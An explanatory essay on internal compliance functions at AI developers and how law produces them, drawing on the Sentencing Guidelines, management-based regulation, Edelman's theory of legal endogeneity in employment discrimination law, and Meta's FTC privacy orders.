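# Internal compliance functions and review processes at AI developers under legal duties

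## What an internal compliance function is and how law produces one

An internal compliance function is the people, policies and procedures inside a firm that are meant to ensure it meets its legal duties and follows its own rules. Banks, hospitals and chemical plants have had them for decades, but they are newer at developers of AI models. Some developers voluntarily created parts of one, such as safety teams and written policies on dangerous capabilities, and laws in the European Union, China and several American states now require some of those parts. Regulators cannot sit in on every decision inside a developer, so governments try to make developers employ people to monitor those decisions.

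Typically, when a developer has a new model almost ready for release, the team that trained it runs the first tests and fixes what it can. A separate evaluation group then looks for severe risks, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The group compares its results with the company's safety framework, the written policy on how the developer tests for such risks and what it does at each level of risk. It sends a report to a committee of senior staff, and one named officer approves or refuses the release. The chief executive can usually overrule that officer, and in some firms a board committee can overrule the chief executive. An engineer who thinks the tests were rushed can raise the matter through a channel that bypasses her manager.

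After the release, the company publishes a summary of the tests and, where a law requires it, informs a regulator. Months later, an auditor may check the file to see whether the tests were done before the approval was signed. Staff may also have used the model inside the company for weeks before its public release, a practice known as internal deployment. A review that starts with the public release comes too late to prevent problems that arose in those weeks.

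### The parts and the three lines

Most compliance functions have the same few parts. The responsible officer is a senior person who answers for compliance by name, and it matters a good deal whom that person reports to and who can dismiss them. A written policy states in advance what the firm will do, so that others can later compare it with what the firm did. Review before release stops work until someone outside the product team approves it. A reporting channel lets staff raise concerns without going through their managers, ideally with protection against retaliation. Internal auditors, who may be staff or contractors, test the firm's controls and report to the board instead of to the managers they test. In an external audit, an independent outside body does the review. A board committee receives the officer's and the auditors' reports and has the power to act on them.

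The three lines model is the usual way to divide this work. The Institute of Internal Auditors promoted it from 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and revised it in 2020. Operating teams are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. A risk or compliance team is the second line and sets rules for those teams and checks them. Internal audit is the third line and checks the first two and reports to the board. In the release above, the training team is the first line, the evaluation group and the signing officer are the second, and the auditor with the file is the third.

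The lines are harder to keep separate at an AI developer than at a bank. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them are researchers who also build models or safeguards. A safety team that designs a safeguard and then judges whether it is good enough belongs to both the first and second lines. The 2020 revision allows some overlap between those two but requires the third to be independent. A developer with a large safety team but no internal audit therefore has nobody assigned to check the safety team.

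### Orders, discounts and lawsuits

Law can produce these parts in four ways. It can require a particular part, require the firm to write and carry out its own plan, reduce penalties for firms that have a working compliance function, or make firms liable when the lack of one causes harm.

The simplest way for law to produce a compliance function is to require it directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires the audit committees of companies listed in the United States to set up a channel through which employees can raise accounting concerns anonymously. The EU's data protection regulation requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management and whom the employer may not dismiss for doing the job. A consent order, a binding settlement with a regulator that sets duties for one named company,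 can be much more detailed. An inspector can easily confirm that an officer or a hotline exists, but it is harder to establish whether anyone listens to them.

The best-known penalty discount is in the US Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, which took effect in 1991 and have been advisory since 2005. The court first sets a base fine, normally the largest of three sums: an amount from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused. The court then calculates a culpability score, starting at five points. It adds points for factors such as the involvement of senior managers in a large firm, earlier offences, or obstruction of justice. It subtracts three points if the firm had an effective compliance and ethics programme at the time of the offence, and five if the firm promptly reported the offence before it faced the threat of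 an investigation, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility. The final score sets the minimum and maximum multipliers for the base fine.

For a base fine of $20 million and no aggravating factors, the sums come out like this:

| The firm's position | Score | Multipliers | Range of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme, no self-report | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $20m to $40m |
| Effective programme only | 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $8m to $16m |
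| Self-report, cooperation and acceptance only | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $1m to $4m |
| Both | −3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $1m to $4m |

The programme alone cuts both ends of the range by 60%. Reporting the offence cuts them by more, and a firm that reports gets no further reduction for having a programme in this example, because the scale stops falling at zero. Much of a programme's value is therefore that it helps the firm find the offence early enough to report it. The programme matters more when the score starts high. A company with 5,000 or more employees whose senior managers took part in the crime starts at ten points, with multipliers of 2.00 to 4.00.

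That same company would probably lose the three-point credit, though. The credit generally disappears if senior people took part in the offence, condoned it or wilfully ignored it, or if the firm unreasonably delayed reporting it. An exception for senior involvement has influenced how firms set up their reporting lines. It lets a firm keep the credit if, among other conditions, the people who run the compliance programme report directly to the board and the programme detected the offence before outsiders did.

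The guidelines also define an "effective" programme. The firm needs standards and procedures, a board that oversees the programme, a senior person in charge, and a day-to-day manager with adequate resources and access to the board. It must train staff, monitor and audit, offer a confidential or anonymous reporting channel, enforce the rules through incentives and discipline, respond to offences, and reassess its risks periodically. One failure does not by itself prove the programme ineffective. Courts have granted the credit to only a handful of convicted organisations. The list has had more influence on prosecutors' decisions about whether to charge a company.

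The Justice Department publishes its criteria for that decision in the *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. Prosecutors ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. One of the more detailed questions is whether the company has ever stopped or changed a transaction because compliance staff objected, which is difficult to answer well with paperwork alone. The September 2024 version added questions on how a company manages the risks of the AI it uses. All of this matters only where there is a possible crime to charge, so a developer gains little from the discount when a duty carries only civil penalties.

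Directors can be liable as well as firms. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has recognised a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they have one and consciously ignore the problems it reveals. Shareholders must prove bad faith, so most suits fail. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, alleging that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for managers to report on it. Managers had followed food regulations at least nominally, but Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board itself had made no effort to monitor the company's central risk. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers. However, the duty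 is owed to the company and its shareholders, and any damages go to the company. It gives directors a strong reason to create a committee and keep minutes, but less reason to care how good the committee's judgement is.

Ordinary liability for harm has further gaps for AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that it applies only after someone has suffered damage, and that a claimant may struggle to show what caused the damage or who should pay: the model's developer, the supplier of its data, a firm that adapted it, or the user.

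### Requiring the firm to plan

The remaining route is to require a plan. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, and David Lazer, a political scientist, gave this kind of law its usual name, management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) distinguishes three stages of a firm's activity at which a rule can intervene. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, specifies what the firm does, such as installing a particular filter. A performance standard specifies the result, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to identify and manage its own risks but lets it choose the technique.

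A later scheme sorts rules by whether they prescribe means or ends, and by whether they target one link in the chain of causes or the whole problem. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) classes management-based rules as "macro-means" because they prescribe a management system to address the whole problem. The corresponding rule that prescribes an end is the general duty, such as Coglianese's example of keeping a workplace free from recognised hazards. A general duty leaves the firm to work out how to organise itself, but the firm faces liability if it gets that wrong.

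American meat inspection shows how a management-based rule operates. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse the hazards at every stage after food enters the plant and to find the "critical control points" where they could remove or reduce each hazard. For each point the processor sets a limit, decides how and how often to check it, writes down what it will do when a check fails, and keeps records throughout. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. The processor does not need advance approval of its plan, but it breaks the rule if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

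Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest when harmful outputs are hard to measure and firms are varied or changing. If government can measure the output cheaply, a performance standard will usually do. If firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, government can find a good technique once and prescribe it to all. When neither is true, a firm knows far more than the regulator about its own risks, and management-based regulation is meant to use that knowledge. The regulator must still be able to make firms take the public goal seriously in their planning and then carry out the plan. Otherwise, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms not to implement costly plans in ways that serve the public.

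Lawmakers must also decide whether to require firms to make a plan, to carry out whatever they have planned, or both. The meat rule requires both. Massachusetts required only the plan in its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) traces the act to a compromise between industry and campaigners who wanted to ban chemicals outright. Firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must study how those chemicals move through their plants and draw up a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, but the act does not require the firm to follow it.

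Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that fixed rules are a poor fit for AI because systems differ in design, training and use, and keep changing. A rule can also miss its target, as when a ban on racial variables fails to stop a model from discriminating by postcode. General performance tests do little better, because a model with thousands of uses can fail in too many ways for a regulator to list. Under their proposal, a developer would document its system's uses and goals, search for possible failures, test the system adversarially during training, and repeat the cycle as things change. It would open those records to regulators and possibly to outside auditors. If a system had a bad record, the regulator might monitor it more closely or require the developer to get its plan approved. They also allow for some fixed rules, such as a prescribed response when a user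 asks a chatbot for help with self-harm.

Coglianese and Crum's case against general prescriptive rules is persuasive, but their case that planning will work instead is weaker for the most advanced models. Only a few companies build these models, in broadly similar ways, so the variety that matters is mostly change over time, which is the second half of Coglianese and Lazer's test. Developers also have a smaller knowledge advantage over regulators than meat processors do. Coglianese and Crum observe that developers are often surprised by what their models can do. They use this to argue against prescribing techniques in advance, but it also limits what a developer can put in a plan. Relying on plans also saves the government less work than it seems to. Coglianese and Crum accept that some form of audit is necessary, since firms may otherwise produce their plans as a formality. A committee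 of the US National Academies found that regulators tend to combine management-system rules with specific ones, and it told them to take account of their own ability to audit and inspect before relying on management-system rules.

### What pollution planning achieved

The best evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states adopted planning laws like the Massachusetts act in the 1990s, which let the economist Lori Snyder Bennear compare plants in those states with plants elsewhere. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants under the planning laws cut their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did, and they were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies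 for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that in an earlier version of the study, regulated plants cut nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere. Laws of the Massachusetts type do not bind a firm to its own plan, so if these laws caused the difference, the planning itself must have contributed, perhaps by making managers look for savings they would otherwise have missed.

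Other studies found effects in the same direction but leave the cause less certain. Ramirez Harrington, in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, also found more pollution prevention at plants in states with mandatory planning, in a sample of large listed companies. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut an average plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%. Those programmes consisted largely of technical help, grants, awards and reporting fees, so part of the apparent effect of a planning duty may come from the advice and attention that accompanied it.

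How long such gains last is less certain. *Does Pollution Prevention Reduce Toxic Releases?*, which covers 1991 to 2001, found that introducing a new prevention technique had a substantial benefit, but that it faded within four to five years unless the plant kept adopting others. This suggests that a plan written once and filed would lose its effect, although the techniques studied were voluntary, so the paper does not measure how long the planning laws worked.

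Coglianese and Nash also reported weaker results than Bennear's. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had come before the programme began. Suppliers whose customers made them adopt environmental management systems reported progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but no difference on other measures. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies deserve wider use but are too unreliable to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Management-based regulation is most attractive where outcomes are hard to measure, but its effects are also hardest to assess there. Bennear could count pounds of chemicals because federal law made plants report them every year. Nobody has a comparable count of the severe harms that an AI developer's plan is supposed to prevent, most of which are rare or have not yet happened.

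Leaving so much to the firm raises two worries. One is symbolic compliance, in which a firm sets up policies and offices that look like compliance but change little of what it does. The other is legal endogeneity, the sociologist Lauren Edelman's term for law taking its content from the practices of the organisations it regulates. A statute that requires "appropriate" procedures invites this, because a judge or regulator deciding what is appropriate will naturally look at what leading firms already do. The two can combine when a court accepts a hollow procedure as the standard, because a firm that adopts it is then complying in full.

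## Equal-employment offices in American companies: when courts adopted the firms' own procedures

Edelman developed the theory of legal endogeneity from the history of American employment discrimination law. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 without saying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and over the following decades federal judges increasingly treated these as evidence that a firm had not discriminated. This history is unusually well documented because medium and large private employers report the race and sex of their employees to the government every year, so researchers can check which of the firms' measures changed the makeup of the workforce.

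### A short statute and a long response

Until the late 1950s American companies discriminated openly. *Corporate Diversity Programs* (2012) reports that they generally offered women and minorities only unskilled jobs with no prospect of promotion. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it unlawful for employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but did not define "discriminate". It also created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency that could not sue employers until 1972. The statute did not require companies to appoint an officer, write a policy or hear complaints.

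From 1971 the Labor Department imposed a more specific duty on companies that sold to the federal government. These contractors had to write affirmative action plans, in which they reviewed their workforce each year and set goals and timetables for employing more women and minorities. The staff member in charge had to have authority, resources and access to top management. This was management-based regulation with numerical goals. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) found that, in a sample of 708 private workplaces, 7% of the contractors never had a plan, while 20% of the firms that had never held a federal contract wrote one.

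Other employers had to guess what would satisfy a court, and many copied the legal system's written rules, hearings and appeals. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, traced the spread of grievance procedures for non-union staff to the civil rights mandates of the 1960s, which had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Large organisations, those close to the public sector and those with a separate personnel department were the most exposed to this pressure. These differences in exposure helped explain how quickly organisations adopted these procedures.

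### From ambiguous law to deference

The grievance procedure of a Washington savings bank, later called Meritor, illustrates how the six stages of Edelman's theory connect. The bank hired Mechelle Vinson as a trainee teller in 1974. She later alleged that her branch manager, Sidney Taylor, had harassed her for years and raped her several times, and that she had been too afraid of him to complain. Taylor denied it. The bank had a general policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that apparently required employees to complain first to their supervisor, who in Vinson's case was Taylor.

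The process begins with *ambiguous law*. Title VII does not mention sexual harassment, and courts began to treat it as sex discrimination only in 1976. When Vinson joined the bank, nobody there could have known whether a court would give its grievance procedure any weight in a case like hers.

Where the law is unclear, personnel managers, consultants and employment lawyers tell employers what it probably means and what to do about it. This is *framing by compliance professionals*. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, describe lawyers reassuring their clients that compliance structures could protect them from liability. These advisers had a stake in the advice, since a firm that fears lawsuits needs a bigger personnel department and more legal help. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, studied this process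 using the case of grievance procedures. They argue that the personnel profession promoted the procedures as a defence against lawsuits, and that employers adopted them partly on that promise. They call the promise a "rational myth", a belief that spreads because it sounds sensible, whether or not anyone has evidence for it. In their account, courts eventually made the promise true by adjusting their idea of fair treatment to include the procedures.

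In the *spread of structures* that follows, firms copy one another until an employer without a grievance procedure looks careless. Edelman calls such offices and procedures symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law. They may also work, so having one does not necessarily mean that a firm's compliance is only symbolic. But a copied design may not suit the problem. A procedure that starts with the supervisor makes sense for a quarrel about shifts but is close to useless when the supervisor is the person accused.

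Managers reinterpret the law inside the firm. Krieger and colleagues review research in which managers treated racism and sexism as personality conflicts or failures of communication, and stretched "diversity" to cover styles of dress. In a grievance procedure, the personnel office can treat a complaint of bias as a clash between two colleagues and settle it with a transfer or a training course. That may well help the person who complained, but nobody has decided whether the company broke the law, and the next complaint about the same manager may look like another isolated quarrel.

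Employees may also treat a firm's procedures as compliance with the law. Someone who loses an internal grievance may conclude that she has no legal claim, and Krieger and colleagues point out that even employees' lawyers may take formal procedures as compliance or think them too costly to challenge. An employee who waits for an internal process to finish may also miss the deadline for filing a charge with the federal agency, which is only 180 days, or 300 in many states. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a pending union grievance does not suspend this time limit. Vinson never used the bank's procedure, and the bank cited this in its defence.

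The last stage is *deference by courts*. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the bank argued that it could not be liable because it had a policy and a procedure and Vinson had not used them. The Supreme Court held that this did not automatically protect the bank. It noted that the policy did not mention sexual harassment and that the procedure apparently required Vinson to complain to Taylor, the supervisor she accused. But it called the existence of the procedure "plainly relevant" and added that the bank's argument would have been much stronger if the procedure had been better at encouraging victims to come forward, which an employer's lawyer could read as advice on how to draft one.

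### Faragher and Ellerth

Twelve years later the Court turned the hint into a rule. Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton in Florida, sued over harassment by two supervisors. Kimberly Ellerth, who worked in sales at the textile company Burlington Industries, said a manager had made advances and threatened her career, though he never carried out the threats. She knew Burlington had a policy against harassment but did not report him to anyone in authority.

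The Court decided both cases on 26 June 1998 and announced the same test. An employer is liable when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile working environment. The employer has a special defence only if the supervisor took no concrete step against the employee, such as dismissing or demoting her. It must then prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided or to avoid harm in some other way. A policy with a complaint procedure is not strictly necessary for the defence, but it is the obvious way to show reasonable care. An employee's unreasonable failure to use the procedure is normally enough to prove the second point.

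The statute had never required a grievance procedure, but an employer without one now had a weaker defence. *Faragher* shows, though, that having a procedure was not enough. Boca Raton lost because it had never distributed its policy to the beach staff, had not tried to keep track of its supervisors' conduct, and had not assured employees that they could bypass a supervisor who harassed them. Meritor's procedure would probably have failed for the last reason.

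The rule also had sources outside corporate practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had told employers since 1980 to take steps to prevent harassment, and the Court drew on an older principle of damages law, that victims should take reasonable steps to limit their own losses. A judge might have reached a similar test from these sources alone. But firms had already made the internal complaint procedure the normal form of prevention, so the Court could build its test around that procedure.

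Lower courts were sometimes less demanding than the Supreme Court had been with Boca Raton. In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy* (2001), a federal appeals court held that distributing an anti-harassment policy was "compelling proof" of reasonable care, unless the employee showed that the employer had adopted or run the policy in bad faith or that it was otherwise defective. The employer formally has to prove the defence, but in practice this reading made the employee prove that the policy did not work, and the employer holds most of the evidence about that.

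The Supreme Court held in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999) that an employer does not owe punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if the manager acted against the employer's good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII. Like the discount in the Sentencing Guidelines, this rule gives a firm a reason to have a compliance programme before anything goes wrong.

### How judges treated the structures

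Famous cases are poor evidence of what ordinary judges do, so Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between merely mentioning a grievance procedure or similar structure, treating it as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and inferring from it that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it was adequate or effective. Only the last counts as deference. The ruling against Boca Raton was not deference by this definition, because the Court looked at how the city had run its policy.

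Judges deferred more often over the period, as the structures became more common. They were most likely to defer when the employee had little clout and when the claim depended on something a judge could not observe. The main example is disparate treatment, the claim that an employer treated someone worse because of, say, her race. The judge has to infer the motive from circumstantial evidence, and an orderly procedure looks like a sign of a fair-minded employer. Judges deferred more often in these cases than in cases about a hostile working environment, where Supreme Court doctrine had made complaint procedures relevant. So they were not simply following *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, which also came at the very end of the sample.

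In the same opinions, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge had deferred to the employer's procedures, after allowing for the judge's political leanings. The effect was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. They argue that judges under time pressure use mental shortcuts, and that seeing a formal procedure makes them think of a rational employer. They also note that most federal judges have held leadership posts in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so a personnel manual may look to them like good management.

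The link between deference and employers' victories is well supported, but its cause is less clear. A judge who already finds an employee's evidence weak may cite the company's policy as a further reason to reject the claim, in which case the deference did not cause the result. Researchers also cannot tell from court opinions how many of the winning employers had in fact discriminated, and cases that settled without an opinion are missing from the studies. The studies do establish that judges often gave employers credit for having compliance structures without asking for evidence that they worked, and that this became more common over time.

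### Which measures changed who became a manager

Whether judges were wrong to credit these structures depends partly on what effect the structures had. Kalev and colleagues combined the government's annual workforce data for their 708 workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, with a survey of when each one adopted seven common measures. They then compared each workplace with itself over time, allowing for national trends and changes in the local labour force. This method controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a long-standing commitment to equality, but not for changes that coincided with a measure, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who both set up a committee and promoted more women.

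The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace adopted each measure. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
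| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The first three measures make a particular person or group responsible for progress, and they had the broadest effects. Training and ratings, which try to change how managers think, had the least effect. The gains look smaller when measured as shares of all managers. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.8%. With an affirmative action plan, white women went from 13.2% to an estimated 14.2%. The data put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so they do not show whether anyone became an executive.

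Assigning responsibility also changed the effects of the other measures. When a firm rated its managers on diversity but had no plan, committee or dedicated staff, the odds that a manager was a white man rose by about a third. In firms with one of those structures, that increase almost disappeared. Mentoring also helped black women much more in those firms, and training helped white women more. Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an organisation with a new goal must give specialists the job of pursuing it and the authority to do so. When everyone shares responsibility for a goal, production quotas and financial targets tend to take priority over it.

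Outside pressure also mattered. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds of a manager being a white woman rose by about 15%, with smaller gains for black women and black men. After a federal review of a contractor's compliance, the odds rose by about 8% for white women and black men. Formal personnel policies had no such benefit, and each additional one was associated with slightly lower odds for black women and black men. Kalev and colleagues suggest that formal rules can inflate the qualifications a job requires.

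An earlier study, published by Edelman and Stephen Petterson in 1999, found that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, although they expanded recruitment programmes that did. Kalev and colleagues found that diversity staff helped even after accounting for recruitment programmes. The difference may be partly because their data covered a longer period, since many earlier studies looked at firms at only one or two points in time. Their results also fit a later study of more than 800 firms over three decades, Kalev and Dobbin's *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, which found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces, mentoring and targeted recruitment led by managers worked very well. A task force draws its members from several departments, so the people who propose a change often have to carry it out.

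The 2006 study bears only indirectly on the courts' practice, because it did not test grievance procedures and it measured who became a manager rather than whether a supervisor harassed a teller. It does show that having a measure is poor evidence that the measure works, since several that firms adopted did nothing for most of the groups they were supposed to help. A judge who wanted better evidence could ask who was responsible for the measure, what authority that person had, and what had changed since the firm adopted it.

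### When symbolic structures work

Edelman brought the theory together in her book *Working Law* (2016), and a symposium in the journal *Law & Social Inquiry* examined it three years later. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) accepts that structures which appear to prohibit discrimination may change little. It lists questions that the book leaves for further research, including when symbolic structures might be effective, why some symbols of compliance become standard and others do not, how far power explains this, and whether legal reform could limit endogeneity. These gaps matter because a theory that explains why ineffective structures survive does not by itself identify which ones are ineffective.

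*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' reinterpretation of law can promote equality at work, but that the logic of the market and of a liberal legal order usually turns it against equality. The same forces block reforms that would make judges less deferential. A personnel manager who tells colleagues that fair promotion is good for business may be more persuasive than one who cites Title VII, but only until fairness and profit conflict.

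The findings on management suggest that a symbolic structure is more likely to become effective if somebody in the firm has the job and the authority to use it, if the firm has set a goal that others can check, and if outsiders sometimes do check. Affirmative action plans at federal contractors had elements of all three. An earlier study of 3,091 contractors, by the economist Jonathan Leonard, found that the hiring goals in their plans had positive effects even though the goals were far too optimistic and almost no employer met them.

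Another contribution to the symposium, *Let's Talk* (2019), applies Edelman's work to financial regulation and picks out three conditions that favour legal endogeneity and symbolic compliance:

- **Ambiguous law.** The statute leaves open what counts as compliance, so the people who must comply get to propose an answer. Title VII did this by leaving discrimination undefined.
- **No clear measure of outcomes.** If nobody can readily observe whether the law has achieved its aim, a court or regulator will look at procedures instead. Judges deferred most where they had to rule on an employer's motive.
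- **Influential intermediaries.** Lawyers, consultants and compliance staff stand between the law and the firm. They decide which procedures count as good practice, and they carry that view from one firm to another and into court.

The essay argues more broadly that powerful firms can influence law twice, by lobbying before it passes and by supplying its practical meaning afterwards. Scholars have extended the argument to privacy law. The conditions describe a tendency, though, and nobody has established how ambiguous the law or how influential the profession must be. The evidence on judicial deference comes from a system in which individuals sue and judges write opinions. Where a regulator deals directly with a few companies, a firm's practice could enter the law through guidance or a settlement long before any judge saw it.

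## Meta's privacy review under orders of the US Federal Trade Commission

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has twice settled privacy charges with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The first settlement led to a 2012 order that required a privacy programme but left most of its design to the company. The second, agreed in 2019 and in force since April 2020, specifies who must run the programme, what they must document before each product launch and who may dismiss them. No US regulator has imposed a more detailed compliance function on a company that now builds AI models. The order covers personal data rather than the dangers of AI models, but a new AI feature that uses people's photos or messages must go through the same review as any other product.

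### Why the FTC works through settlements

The FTC brings most of its privacy cases under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which does not mention privacy programmes and generally allows no fine for a first offence. In 2012 a member of the public urged the FTC to fine Facebook for sharing information that users had marked as private. The FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek a penalty for those violations, but that Facebook could face one if it broke the order.

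A consent order can also contain duties that the agency might not win at trial. Meta (2024) argued that in a contested case the FTC may only forbid conduct and may not order a company to take positive steps. If that is right, the FTC can obtain a board committee or a product review only from a company that agrees to it. Companies agree because they avoid a trial and usually admit nothing, but the orders typically bind them for 20 years. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market advocacy group, proposed ending orders after five or ten years. This would spare companies from duties written for products they no longer sell. Facebook's history is an argument against shorter terms, since the FTC opened its investigation into breaches of the 2012 order six years after issuing that order.

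The 2012 order required a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address risks, with an employee responsible for it and an outside assessment every two years. In April 2013 Facebook (2013) told the FTC that the first assessment had found the programme to be operating effectively. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers carried out the assessment, testing Facebook's controls against criteria that Facebook's management had set. The firm reached a similar conclusion for the two years to February 2017, during which Facebook learned that a quiz app had passed data on tens of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

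This is close to what Edelman means by legal endogeneity. The order required reasonable controls, Facebook described the controls it had, and the assessor confirmed that they matched the description, but nobody had to ask whether they were the right controls.

### What the 2020 order added

In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had misled users about how far they could control their data and what outside developers could see, and that its privacy programme was inadequate. Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and accepted a new order. The table compares the compliance functions that the two orders required.

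| | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Product review | No separate review of each product | Documented review before every new or changed product, service or practice |
| Responsible staff | One or more employees chosen by the company | Compliance officers whom a board committee approves, and whom the company can remove only if most of the committee agrees |
| Chief executive | No personal certification | Signs a certification every quarter and a broader one every year |
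| Board | No assigned role | Independent privacy committee that meets at least four times a year |
| Outside assessor | Reports every two years | Also meets the committee every quarter, and may not rely mainly on management's word |

Many of the clauses in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) respond to particular failures. The government had alleged, for example, that Facebook went easier on outside developers who broke its rules if they brought in a lot of revenue. In deciding how to respond to a violation, the order allows the company to consider only the violation's severity and effects, the developer's malicious conduct or record, and the law. To address the weakness of the earlier assessments, the order bars the assessor from relying mainly on management's assertions. The assessor must also list the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence is sufficient.

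The drafters also tried to protect the committee from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes but less than two-thirds. Facebook had to amend its corporate charter to require a two-thirds vote to remove a committee member for good-faith work on privacy. A separate committee of independent directors controls nominations to the board and to the privacy committee. The privacy committee must spend part of each quarterly meeting with the assessor without managers present.

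According to the FTC, the personal certification exposes Zuckerberg to civil and criminal penalties. But the order entitles him to rely on his personal knowledge, certifications from staff who run the programme, and summaries and incident reports. If his subordinates have all signed, he is therefore fairly safe from those penalties unless he knows that they are wrong. Still, the arrangement creates a chain of named people who have each certified something in writing, and it gives all of them a reason to ask questions before they sign.

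Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement. According to a summary of their dissents by the law firm ZwillGen, they wanted the FTC to hold executives individually liable and feared that the committee would mostly handle paperwork and have little power. The order gives the committee control over appointments and access to information, but no power to stop a product.

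The order's influence may extend well beyond Meta. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that privacy lawyers study FTC settlements much as they study court precedents. The terms one company negotiates can therefore become a model of good practice for others. Any settlement that follows the FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers would probably include some of the same terms.

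### One feature goes through the review

Suppose an Instagram team wants an AI assistant to suggest captions for the photos on a user's phone, including photos the user has not posted. The photos may show children, medical letters or people who do not use Instagram. Before launch, the company has to assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users get adequate notice and, if necessary, a chance to consent. The reviewers then have to decide whether the feature poses a material risk to privacy. The order's examples of such a risk include completely new products, material changes in data collection, products aimed at minors, and anything involving health, financial or biometric information.

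The caption feature would qualify, so Meta must write a Privacy Review Statement describing what data the feature collects, what users are told, the risks and the safeguards. The statement must also list any other known safeguards that Meta decided not to use, with its reasons. For example, the assistant could analyse the photos on the phone without uploading them. If the team rejects that option because the captions would be worse, it must give that reason in the statement, which an assessor or an FTC lawyer may later read.

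The review can end in approval, approval with conditions or rejection. For example, reviewers might approve a photo-captioning feature on condition that it is off by default and that Meta deletes the uploaded photos after producing the captions. Meta says a technical team checks before launch that the engineers have built what they promised.

After the quarter ends, the compliance officers include the statement in a report to the chief executive and the assessor. The assessor receives the full statement at least 21 days before the privacy committee meets and can raise it there. The chief executive and the compliance officers then certify to the FTC that the programme complies with the order in all material respects. The FTC receives the quarterly report only if it asks for it.

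The order's wording limits what the FTC can learn from these records. It calls the result of a review a "decision or recommendation" and does not expressly forbid a launch after a rejection. It also requires descriptions only of products that the company eventually introduced. The records can therefore show the conditions that reviewers attached to the caption feature, but they need not show how many other ideas reviewers stopped. The Justice Department's criteria suggest asking whether compliance staff have ever blocked anything, and a prosecutor might need other sources to find out.

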